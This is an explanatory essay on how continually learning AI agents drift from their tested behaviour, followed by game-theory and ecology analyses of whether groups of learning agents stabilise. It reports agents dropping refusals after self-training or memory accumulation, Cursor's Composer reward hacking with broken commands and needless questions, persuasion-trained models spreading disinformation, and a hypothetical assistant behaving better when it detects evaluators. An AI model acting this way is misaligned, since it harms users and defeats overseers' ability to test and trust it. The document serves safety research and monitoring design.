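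Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether a model drifts from its tested behaviour when it trains itself. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning leads to undesirable or harmful results. In one method they examined, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they tested was less safe after this training. They repeated the training with two models, measuring safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that it declined gradually. The problems the models invented contained no openly harmful material.

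SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, because several of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions, which have had little safety training to forget. A model that practises only problem-solving may also learn to treat every request as a problem to solve. Deliberately bad data causes drift faster, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a very small amount of harmful training can destabilise a model's refusals.

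### Feedback that rewards saying yes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates a different cause with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Evaluators test it in January, before release, and find that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, perhaps explaining that they are security professionals who need the code to test their own systems. Many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually have a good reason. Without anyone attacking it, CodeBot drops its refusals more readily over thousands of conversations, and the January test no longer describes its behaviour.

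CodeBot's inference may even be correct. If 95 of every 100 people who object are honest, giving way pleases those 95, but it also pleases the five who aren't, and their victims never rate the conversation. The feedback records the harm done by refusing but not the harm done by helping the wrong person, so more of the same feedback won't correct the error.

CodeBot could also learn techniques for breaking into systems by working with honest security researchers, including material that its developer had filtered out of the original training data. It could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more carefully than it answers ordinary users. D measured on a fixed set of test questions would then be too low.

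A system can also drift within one conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, measured how often an agent that had first refused a dangerous request carried it out later in the same session. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss this. The change normally ends with the session, but it can carry over into the next one if the agent saves a note that this user has permission.

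Shao and colleagues watched an agent learn a bad rule from customer ratings. The agent handled 100 simulated service requests, storing each exchange and its rating, and every ten rounds the researchers tested it on ten questions. It behaved well until about round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Ten questions give only a coarse measurement, but the logs record the event that set off the change.

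The researchers then tested how susceptible other models are, using 40 cases in which an agent's memory made a harmful shortcut look successful. In one medical case, the memories made reassurance look successful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models took the harmful option in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the figure measures how easily these models follow a bad precedent, not how often they would encounter one in ordinary work.

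### Harmless experience that makes agents less safe

A system can drift even when the feedback isn't misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models save lessons from entirely harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator. The models' weights stayed fixed, but at each step the agent looked up its three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how many they carried out.

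Every model did worse with its memories than without them. A longer prompt can also make a model less reliable, so as a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

| Model | Before learning | With memories | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
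| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and concluded that the memories showed it how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. For example, a memory about lighting a stove is useful, but it becomes dangerous if someone asks the agent to start a fire. Giving the agent more memories at a time made it less safe, even though each memory was harmless on its own.

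Part of the apparent decline in safety comes from the agent becoming more competent. In some cases, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously failed. This explained 5% of GPT-4o's switches on the web tasks and 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the household tasks. An agent that was safe only because it made formatting errors had never really passed the test, though this distinction doesn't matter to the people it harms.

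In the study by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from ordinary programming work over three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that ended in working harmful code rose by much less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the agent often neither refused nor succeeded.

In another experiment, a program rearranged the steps by which an agent solved coding problems and kept whatever arrangement scored best. The final arrangement had the agent produce three solutions and choose one. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most dangerous. Nothing in the arrangement looks unsafe, so someone who reviewed only the design would probably have approved it.

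The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist drift better. But every model that Zhao and colleagues tried drifted in the same direction on all three of their sets of harmful tasks. The agents also learned in memory, the form of learning that products already use.

### Jobs that reward bad conduct

Developers can choose training tasks that don't reward misconduct, but once a system learns on the job, the job determines which behaviour is rewarded. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how jobs change people. Staff whose employer rewards billable hours can become less honest about their time, and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. Similarly, an agent that learns from its results at work will come to resemble the kind of agent that gets good results there.

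At least one product already learns from its users in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Cursor releases a new version every five hours. Users kept the model's changes to their code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work, which developers call reward hacking. It issued broken commands, which were not penalised, and asked needless questions to put off risky edits. The harm was small and the company noticed it, but it happened in a product that customers were already using.

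El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. They trained the model on the winning versions, and in one variant also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Then they compared its output on new items with the original model's.

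The trained models usually won more often, but most of them also misled more, even though the prompts told them to stay truthful. The trained Qwen model's social media posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of contests, while the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

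The headline percentages make the effect look larger than it is. Qwen's disinformation rose by 189%, but on about a thousand stories that is an increase from roughly 17 misleading posts to 49. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, from 7.78% to 5.53% in the variant with readers' comments, though every other kind of harm increased in both models.

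People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so what the models learned from simulated buyers does work on real ones. It is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general. Their experiment supports the claim that rewarding persuasion can make a model less honest, but it had only one round of training, so it can't show whether the effect would grow or level off over months of use.

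### Agents that revise their own goals

The most speculative cause is that an agent might think about its goals and change them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses the researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions, notice that many concern welfare, and decide that maximising welfare is what matters. The result can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as the conclusion that we should kill everyone to end all suffering.

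According to the post, several things are likely to set off such reflection. An agent that should be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases in which it can't be all three, and may resolve the conflict by ranking them. It will face situations for which nobody has worked out what people want. It may change its mind about a basic fact, such as what consciousness is, and then have to reconsider any value that depended on its old view. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

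An agent that keeps learning can drift because it can reason its way to a strange view, save that view in memory and start from it next time.

Some researchers doubt that reflection is likely to change an agent's highest goals. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and if its starting values are good enough, reflection might strengthen them, as Anthropic seems to expect. No experiment described here has so far shown an agent rewriting its highest goals through reflection, but the possibility is a reason to watch what agents write in their memories.

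### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that retesting a learning system after every update would be ideal, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They propose testing the system's trajectory, which is how its behaviour changes as it learns. They describe behaviour at any moment by what the system can do and what it tends to do. They then ask which combinations of these the system could reach, how likely each one is, and where a particular copy is heading.

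The first tool would be a sandbox, a closed environment where a copy of the system works through many sessions of simulated work. Some sessions would follow a script, some would use simulated customers who react to the system, and some would let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, evaluators would turn off the copy's learning and run ordinary tests. This also addresses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's concern that a system that learns during testing may learn to pass tests.

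A predictive monitor would then be trained on the recorded paths. This program takes a system's present state and the work ahead of it and estimates how it will behave later. For learning in context, a statistical model can already predict how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence builds up in a conversation. For learning through changes to memory or weights, predictive monitoring is still mostly a plan.

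It may not be possible to forecast these paths far ahead. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies start a distance δ apart, after a time t they are about δe^(λt) apart, where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the gap reaches some size Δ, at

t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement helps only a little, because the length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If differences double every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by just over three weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning systems could behave like this but don't show that any do.

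The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states that nearby paths lead into and then stay near. A service agent that grants one customer a bad refund and gets a good rating for it grants more refunds and settles into being lax, while an identical agent that never meets that customer settles into being strict. Tests in a sandbox without that customer would show only strict agents. Testing can prove that a danger exists by finding one bad path, but can't rule out danger however many good paths it finds. An attacker will also search for the inputs the evaluators left out.

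The experiments on misevolution give mixed evidence on whether drift can be predicted. When models trained their own weights, safety fell steadily enough that someone who had seen the first hundred steps could have roughly predicted the next hundred. The service agent that learned from ratings showed no warning signs for 50 rounds, and then a single event changed its behaviour. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then mostly stayed high. Evaluators can probably forecast slow average trends in a population of such agents, but they are much less likely to predict when a particular agent will go wrong.

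Developers can choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. Under a contractive update rule, two copies that have the same experiences move closer together at every step, so small differences die out. The agent can still drift away from the tested behaviour unless the rule also pulls it back towards the tested version, because its experiences determine where it ends up regardless of where it started. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest pausing or reversing learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system, and stopping an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. They acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore these measures.

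### Bounded updates

Forecasting matters less if the system can't drift far from its tested behaviour. Updates are bounded if D(0, t) ≤ ε for every t, where ε is the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting such limits and automatically re-evaluating a system when it reaches one. Limiting the size of each update doesn't keep the total drift within ε, as the 0.2% example shows.

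D depends on which requests are measured. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a system could change its answer to every dangerous request while D was only 0.1%, so an overseer would need a separate and much stricter limit for those requests. Limiting how far the weights move is not enough either, because a small movement in the wrong direction can stop the model from refusing. *RefusalGuard* therefore restricts changes along the directions inside the model that control refusing and leaves the others free. In its tests, the model still refused almost as reliably after harmful training, but it became slightly less useful.

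A developer can also check each update before the system keeps it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a good update and a bad one can earn the same score. In one test world, an agent must cross a room without disturbing some sushi. Two programs reach the goal in the same number of steps, but one knocks the sushi aside, and a check of only the score and step count can't tell them apart. The method searches for an alternative update that scores the same as the proposed one but behaves differently, runs both from the same starting state, and asks a language model whether the proposed update is the riskier of the two. If it finds no such alternative, it leaves the system unchanged.

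Over ten rounds of self-updating in these simple worlds, 30.39% of runs became less safe at some point under the ordinary check, compared with 0.43% under the new one. The method was also tested on more realistic customer-service tasks, though not over ten rounds. There it spotted harmful updates better than existing checks did, but made more mistakes than in the simple worlds. Duan and colleagues note that an update can be safer than an alternative and still be unsafe. The method also needs a system that can replay its work from a saved state, which is easy in a simulator but harder when an agent has done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

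### Readable memories

Many writers on the subject would prefer systems to store what they learn as text, because people and programs can check it. Abbas and colleagues recommend putting new facts and preferences in memory first, watching how the system uses them, and then, after thorough tests, moving only those that prove stable into the weights.

The evidence on harmless experience weakens part of this case. A reviewer who read the memories in those experiments would have found sensible advice about websites and stoves, and nothing to delete. The harm came from the memories' combined effect on a model whose internal workings nobody can read. Reviewers can spot some faults in text, such as a rule that refunds earn good ratings, but they can't predict behaviour from a list of innocent notes.

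A more dependable advantage of memory is that a supervisor can remove it. In the 40 misleading cases, the same models made no harmful choices without their memories. Restoring an older copy of the weights is just as effective, but it discards everything the system has learned since, whereas a supervisor can remove one group of notes and keep the rest. This is a strong argument for learning in memory wherever it works well enough.

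### Regular retraining and quicker correction

A developer could also let the system drift and correct it regularly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a short session of character training each day, before the new version is released. This training teaches a model the values and manner its developer intends. In the earlier example, with random flips of 0.2% a day, the share of changed decisions climbs towards one half. If each daily session restored a tenth of the changed decisions, the share would level off at just under 2%.

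Nobody has shown that a session can restore that much, day after day, without losing what the system has usefully learned. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Reminding agents that their memories were "for reference only" raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, but it had been 99.4% before the agent learned anything. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. These were first attempts with simple methods, and proper character training may do better.

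Continual learning could also make systems safer over time. When a frozen model misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, its developer usually adds a line to its instructions and waits for the next release. A system that learns could be taught the right response within hours. The same post describes this as a real benefit but says it is uncertain whether methods that teach skills well will teach values equally well. The repair also can't begin until someone notices the fault. Cursor could see broken commands in its own records, but a person who receives dangerous help from a CodeBot has no reason to report it.

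## Whether systems that learn from one another settle down

A system that learns alone can drift, but its task usually stays much the same. When the systems around it are also learning, the task changes because each system's best response shifts as the others learn, which researchers call non-stationarity. For example, if a pricing program learns to undercut a rival and the rival then adjusts its own prices, what the first program learned is out of date.

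The case for worrying about groups of learning systems assumes that they may never settle down. Mathematicians and economists have studied whether such groups do so since the 1950s, mostly using learners far simpler than language models. Their results support the assumption for some groups and contradict it for others.

### Games, learning rules and moving targets

In mathematics, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A learning rule determines how a player changes its behaviour in response to what has happened. The group is at an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as players can choose between actions at random. His proof doesn't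 show that learners will find an equilibrium, or that an equilibrium is stable, meaning that the group returns to it after a small disturbance.

A system learning alone can find out what an action is worth by trying it often enough and averaging the results. *ALSO* (2026), which presents a method for language-model agents in simulated conversations, shows formally why this fails when other agents are learning too. It writes an agent's reward as an expected value plus an error term, which includes the effect of opponents changing their behaviour. More data doesn't remove that part of the error, because the older data describe how opponents used to behave.

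In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model kept revising the bonus rewards of a team of learning agents during training. The bonuses were only about 5% as large as the main reward, but they changed faster than the agents could adapt, so the team failed to learn properly.

Two customer-service agents that keep notes on each other are moving targets too, even if their weights are frozen.

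### Two learners and one product

Suppose a bank's detection program divides its checks between two payment channels, A and B, and a criminal's program divides its fraud between the same two. Let x describe the split of checks, from −1 (all on B) to 1 (all on A), and let y describe the split of fraud in the same way. The bank does well when both programs lean towards the same channel, so its payoff is xy and the criminal's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both programs split evenly, because if either leaned towards a channel, the other could increase its payoff by adjusting its own split.

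Each program now learns by moving a little in whichever direction improves its own payoff. With a step size of η, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηxₜ

In other words, the checks follow the fraud and the fraud moves away from the checks. After one step, the squared distance from equilibrium is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 100 steps it has grown by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. The two programs circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and get further from it each time, although each of them always moves in a direction that would help if the other stood still. Since neither x nor y can go beyond 1, they end up sweeping between the extremes.

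Small changes to the updating give quite different results. The table starts the programs at a distance of 1 and gives each version the same amount of learning, which means 1,000 steps when the step size is 0.01 and 100 steps otherwise. (It ignores the limits on x and y.)

| How the programs update | Distance afterwards | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Together, η = 0.1 | 1.64 | Spiral outwards |
| Together, η = 0.01 | 1.05 | Spiral outwards slowly |
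| In turn, η = 0.1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | Circle for ever |
| Together, η = 0.1, each also losing 1% of its lean per step | 0.61 | Settle |
| Together, η = 0.1, after a trial step | 0.61 | Settle |

When the programs take turns, the criminal's program responds to where the checks are now, so its rule becomes yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηxₜ₊₁. The quantity x² + y² + ηxy then stays constant, so the programs don't spiral, but they never reach equilibrium either. In the fourth version, each program slowly forgets what it has learned, which damps the motion. In the last version, called the extra-gradient method, each program calculates where an ordinary step would take them both, returns to where it was, and then moves in the direction that would have been right from the calculated position. This requires knowing or estimating the other program's next move.

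### Cycles and chaos

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this circling result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learners use a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, but a penalty stops it from committing to one too quickly. Several standard learning methods belong to this family.

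If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns infinitely often to within any chosen distance of its starting point. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and also for networks of players where every linked pair plays a zero-sum game. As in the fraud example, a quantity that measures distance from equilibrium never changes, so play can't get closer. The theorem assumes continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps. In a zero-sum game, these learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

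Learners that keep returning close to their earlier behavior can still follow a complicated path. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer had two learners play rock-paper-scissors, each adjusting how often it chose each move to raise its average score. Some starting points led to orderly paths, and others led to the kind of chaos that limits weather forecasts. So even two learners with three moves each, following exact rules without any randomness, can be unpredictable in practice.

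Rock-paper-scissors is a very particular game, so Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, looked at what is typical by drawing payoffs at random and then holding them fixed. Each of their p players keeps a score Q for every action and updates it by

Q(t+1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + π(t)

where π is what the action would have earned against the others' current behaviour and α is the rate of forgetting. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a higher β means that it favours high-scoring actions more strongly. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has very many actions, the group settles on a unique stable state only if

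α/β > √(e(p − 1))

with e ≈ 2.718. The right-hand side is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. For the same β, players in a group of a hundred have to forget about ten times as fast as players in a pair if the group is to settle. An agent with a good memory is what customers want, but in this model it is also what keeps the group from settling.

Below that threshold, the outcome depends on whether the players' interests conflict. Players with opposed payoffs mostly fall into chaos, with calm periods followed by turbulent ones, as in financial markets. Players with shared interests settle into one of several states, depending on where they began. Some groups looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a tester who stopped watching early would have wrongly concluded that they would not settle.

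Real jobs don't have random payoffs, and computing limits kept the simulations to five players or fewer. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that with enough players, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises, in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have such an equilibrium. This is compatible with Sanders and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because they give each player a huge number of actions, whereas the 2023 theorem requires the number of players to be large compared with the number of actions. A few negotiating agents that can write anything they like are closer to the games Sanders and colleagues studied, and a thousand programs that each choose between two suppliers are closer to the games the theorem covers.

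### Why no rule works for every game

The extra-gradient method settles the fraud game, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that what players know about one another limits what any learning rule can guarantee. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's behaviour and its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, even in games that have only one equilibrium. The theorem doesn't assume that the players are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

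One of their proofs uses a game with three players and two actions. The first player gains by differing from the second, the second by differing from the third, and the third by differing from the first. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random, 50–50. Suppose some uncoupled rule did converge in this game and in all games close to it, and the first player is at 51–49 while the others are at 50–50. In the original game, the first player is off equilibrium and ought to move back. But if the third player's payoffs were slightly different, 51–49 would be the first player's equilibrium behaviour and it ought to stay. The first player can't see the third's payoffs, so it must act the same way in both games. For the rule to be right in the second game, the first player has to stay at 51–49 in both.

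The same argument applies to the other two, so no player corrects its own deviations. The diagonal entries of the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium are therefore all zero. The matrix's eigenvalues, which are the rates at which disturbances grow or die out, have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so they also add up to zero. The theorem's definition of convergence requires every disturbance to die out, which means each eigenvalue must have a negative real part. Numbers with negative real parts can't add up to zero, so the rule can't exist.

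AI systems with different owners are in much the same position, because a company can see a rival's prices but not its objectives. The theorem also assumes smooth, deterministic adjustment based only on the current state of play, so it doesn't cover systems that randomise or keep a long record of the past. The same two economists, Hart and Mas-Colell, studied random rules in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006). One of these rules does reach approximate equilibria, according to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022).

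Even players who know everyone's payoffs may fail to reach an equilibrium in some games. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers learning processes that are continuous and deterministic and that stay at an equilibrium once they are there. It gives a two-player game, with three actions each, in which every such process fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. The game's equilibria form a closed ring inside a space of strategies that has no hole. Such a process can't bring every path onto the ring, just as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

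The ring depends on a coincidence in the payoffs, and almost any small change to them breaks it into separate points. For games without such coincidences, the paper describes a process that always converges, but it sidesteps the problem by first finding an equilibrium and then moving every player straight towards it. The known methods for finding an equilibrium can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help. In the 2022 version, Milionis and colleagues give a range of games in which no process of this kind can reliably bring all the players to within about 0.09 of their best payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1.

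These theorems show that no learning rule makes every possible group of agents settle down. A particular market or office full of agents may still settle, and a regulator would have to study that group to find out.

### May's criterion for large groups

Other researchers ignore the members' goals and study how many connections a group can have before it becomes unstable. The ecologist Robert May asked this about species in 1972. His calculation suggested that a richer web of species would absorb shocks less well, contrary to what many ecologists believed.

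*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists the assumptions. A community has S members. Left alone, each returns to its normal level after a disturbance at a rate d. Any given pair interacts with probability C, called the connectance. The strength of each interaction is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so σ measures how strongly members typically affect one another. For large S, the eigenvalues that govern small disturbances fill a disk with radius σ√(SC) centred on −d. Disturbances die out if the whole disk lies to the left of zero, so the community is stable when

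σ√(SC) < d

If time is measured so that d = 1, the condition takes its usual form, σ√(SC) < 1. With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.1, S must be below 1,000. Doubling the strength of the interactions lowers that limit to 250. In large groups, the change from stable to unstable is abrupt. A community of 900 would almost certainly be stable and one of 1,100 almost certainly unstable, even though both have the same kinds of members and links.

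The criterion mainly limits how many others affect each member, rather than the total number of members. That number is roughly SC, which is 100 at the limit in this example. A million agents with the same σ would satisfy the criterion if each were affected by only 50 others. May also noted that arranging the interactions in separate blocks makes stability more likely. Communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable, but about 35% were stable when the same number of links was confined to three groups of four. An overseer who can't limit the number of agents might still be able to limit how many others each one responds to.

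The obvious objection is that real networks aren't random. Tropical forests and coral reefs are full of species and persist, as Jacquet (2016) points out, and *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) adds that sparse Arctic communities often fluctuate more than rainforests. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found that the type of interaction matters a great deal. When links come in predator–prey pairs, where one side gains and the other loses, the limit on σ√(SC) rises from d to

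d / (1 − E(|X|)²/σ²)

where E(|X|) is the average size of an interaction, ignoring its sign. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the limit in the example rises from 1,000 members to about 7,600. Pairs that help each other, or that harm each other, make a community less stable. Realistic structure doesn't always help, though, since arranging the predators and prey in a realistic food web made stability less likely.

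By this reasoning, a population of fraud programs and detectors should be steadier than a population of trading programs that copy one another's purchases. The two-learner example is consistent with this, since its programs work against each other and settle with only a little forgetting. But nobody has measured σ or C for a real population of AI agents, so the figure of 1,000 only illustrates the formula.

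Ecologists still argue about how far May's conclusion extends. The 2024 paper shows that even random systems can become more stable as they grow, and *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) uses a different mathematical method to dispute the broad conclusion. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats the model as a baseline and notes that May urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems stable. Companies can connect a thousand agents in an afternoon, so a new network of agents won't have had the very long time that ecosystems have had to lose their unstable arrangements.

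### What helps learners settle

Learners that never settle can still do reasonably well on average. Game theorists measure this by regret, the difference between what a player earned per round and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

Regret = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, othersₜ) − u(actualₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds and u is the player's payoff. If every player's regret shrinks towards zero, the record of the group's play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint behaviour in which no player could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Many simple learning rules guarantee this without any player knowing the others' payoffs. In the fraud example, the programs that take turns average an even split over each circuit, which is the equilibrium.

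The average may be all that matters to a bank concerned only with its losses over the year, but for other purposes it is misleading. If a hundred car-charging programs all switch back and forth together between two half-hours, the average load in each is 50 cars, but the cable has to carry 100. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) points out that such guarantees usually concern the whole history of play rather than what the players are doing at the end. The equilibrium itself can also be poor. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are always worse than some alternative.

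In their 2003 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell list several kinds of easier games, in which uncoupled learners can reach an ordinary equilibrium. One is the two-player zero-sum game, where each player knows the other's payoffs because they are its own with the sign reversed. Learners in these games still need a suitable rule, such as extra-gradient, because the family of rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied usually cycles. Another kind is the potential game, where a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own position, so the players are in effect working together to increase it.

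A learner can also take account of how others will learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two such methods, known as opponent shaping. In one, the agent uses an explicit model of its opponent to consider how its own actions will affect the opponent's next update. The other achieves something similar without the model. In repeated games, agents trained this way rediscovered strategies known to game theorists. Opponent shaping could make groups steadier, but an agent good at influencing what others learn could also do so for its own benefit.

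Developers who train several language-model agents together have mostly updated them in turn. *EviDARL* (2026) trains one agent to gather evidence from tables and another to reason from it. Updating both at once was unstable because each agent's objective shifted whenever the other changed, so the method alternates between them for several cycles, freezing one while it trains the other. *SAT* (2026) updates the language models in a team one at a time, with a guarantee of steady improvement.

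The practice is not universal. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) jointly trains one model that answers users and another that gives safety feedback. It describes the updates as alternating, but they can run in parallel. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) still lists keeping learning stable when systems adapt to one another as an open problem.

Staggering works in these projects because one developer owns all the agents and decides whose turn it is, and because the agents are working towards a common result. A supermarket can't freeze a rival's pricing program while its own catches up. In a contest like the fraud game, taking turns only makes the strategies circle instead of spiral, so they still don't settle down. Slower updates are easier to arrange because each owner can slow its own system, but doing so gives faster rivals an advantage.

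### Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the learners in these theorems, language models start with expectations from their training, can reason about what an opponent intends, and can talk to one another. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that these abilities help. If agents learn their opponents' strategies from the history of play and plan good responses, their behaviour in an endlessly repeated game eventually matches an equilibrium. The agents have to work out the opponent's whole strategy and consider the long-term effects of their own. Agents that only predict the opponent's next move shouldn't be expected to find equilibria that depend on future rewards and punishments.

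This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which doesn't cover agents that remember the whole history. The paper tests the idea in five repeated games in which agents play against copies of themselves. This setting is favourable because an agent's expectations are more likely to be right when its opponent reasons the same way.

Smaller models can behave very differently. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 matches between agents built on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each match, two agents played ten rounds of a game with two actions, A and B. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, to Harmony, where both do best by always choosing A. In half the matches, the agents could exchange non-binding, one-sentence messages before each round.

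Without messages, agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. A player choosing by coin toss, even with a biased coin, would switch at most half the time, so the switching was systematic. Among the agents built on Qwen 2.5, 91.5% switched after every round. With messages, the overall switching rate fell to 18.9%, and average scores rose in all four games.

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Messages made agents switch significantly more in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all five were framed as social or team situations.

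The alternation looks more like a habit of certain small models than an effect of non-stationarity. The Qwen agents also alternated in Harmony, where A is the better choice whatever the other player does, so changes in the other player's behavior gave them no reason to switch. Most of the pairs that alternated perfectly there chose A together and then B together, which Lorè and colleagues show can't come from two players copying each other's last move. The experiment is good evidence that a group of language models can fail to settle even in a game where settling is easy, and that communication can help. But it covers only ten rounds, the weights were frozen, and the study deliberately left out models trained to reason.

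Influence between models can also depend on the order of events. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, connected two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One type of output appeared about 25% of the time when a copy received the other's messages, compared with about 4% when either copy ran alone. In a separate demonstration, five fixed questions led to different answers when asked in reverse order. Recorded messages had much the same effect as live ones, so the change didn't depend on the two models adapting to each other. GPT-2 is too old and too small to show how current agents behave.

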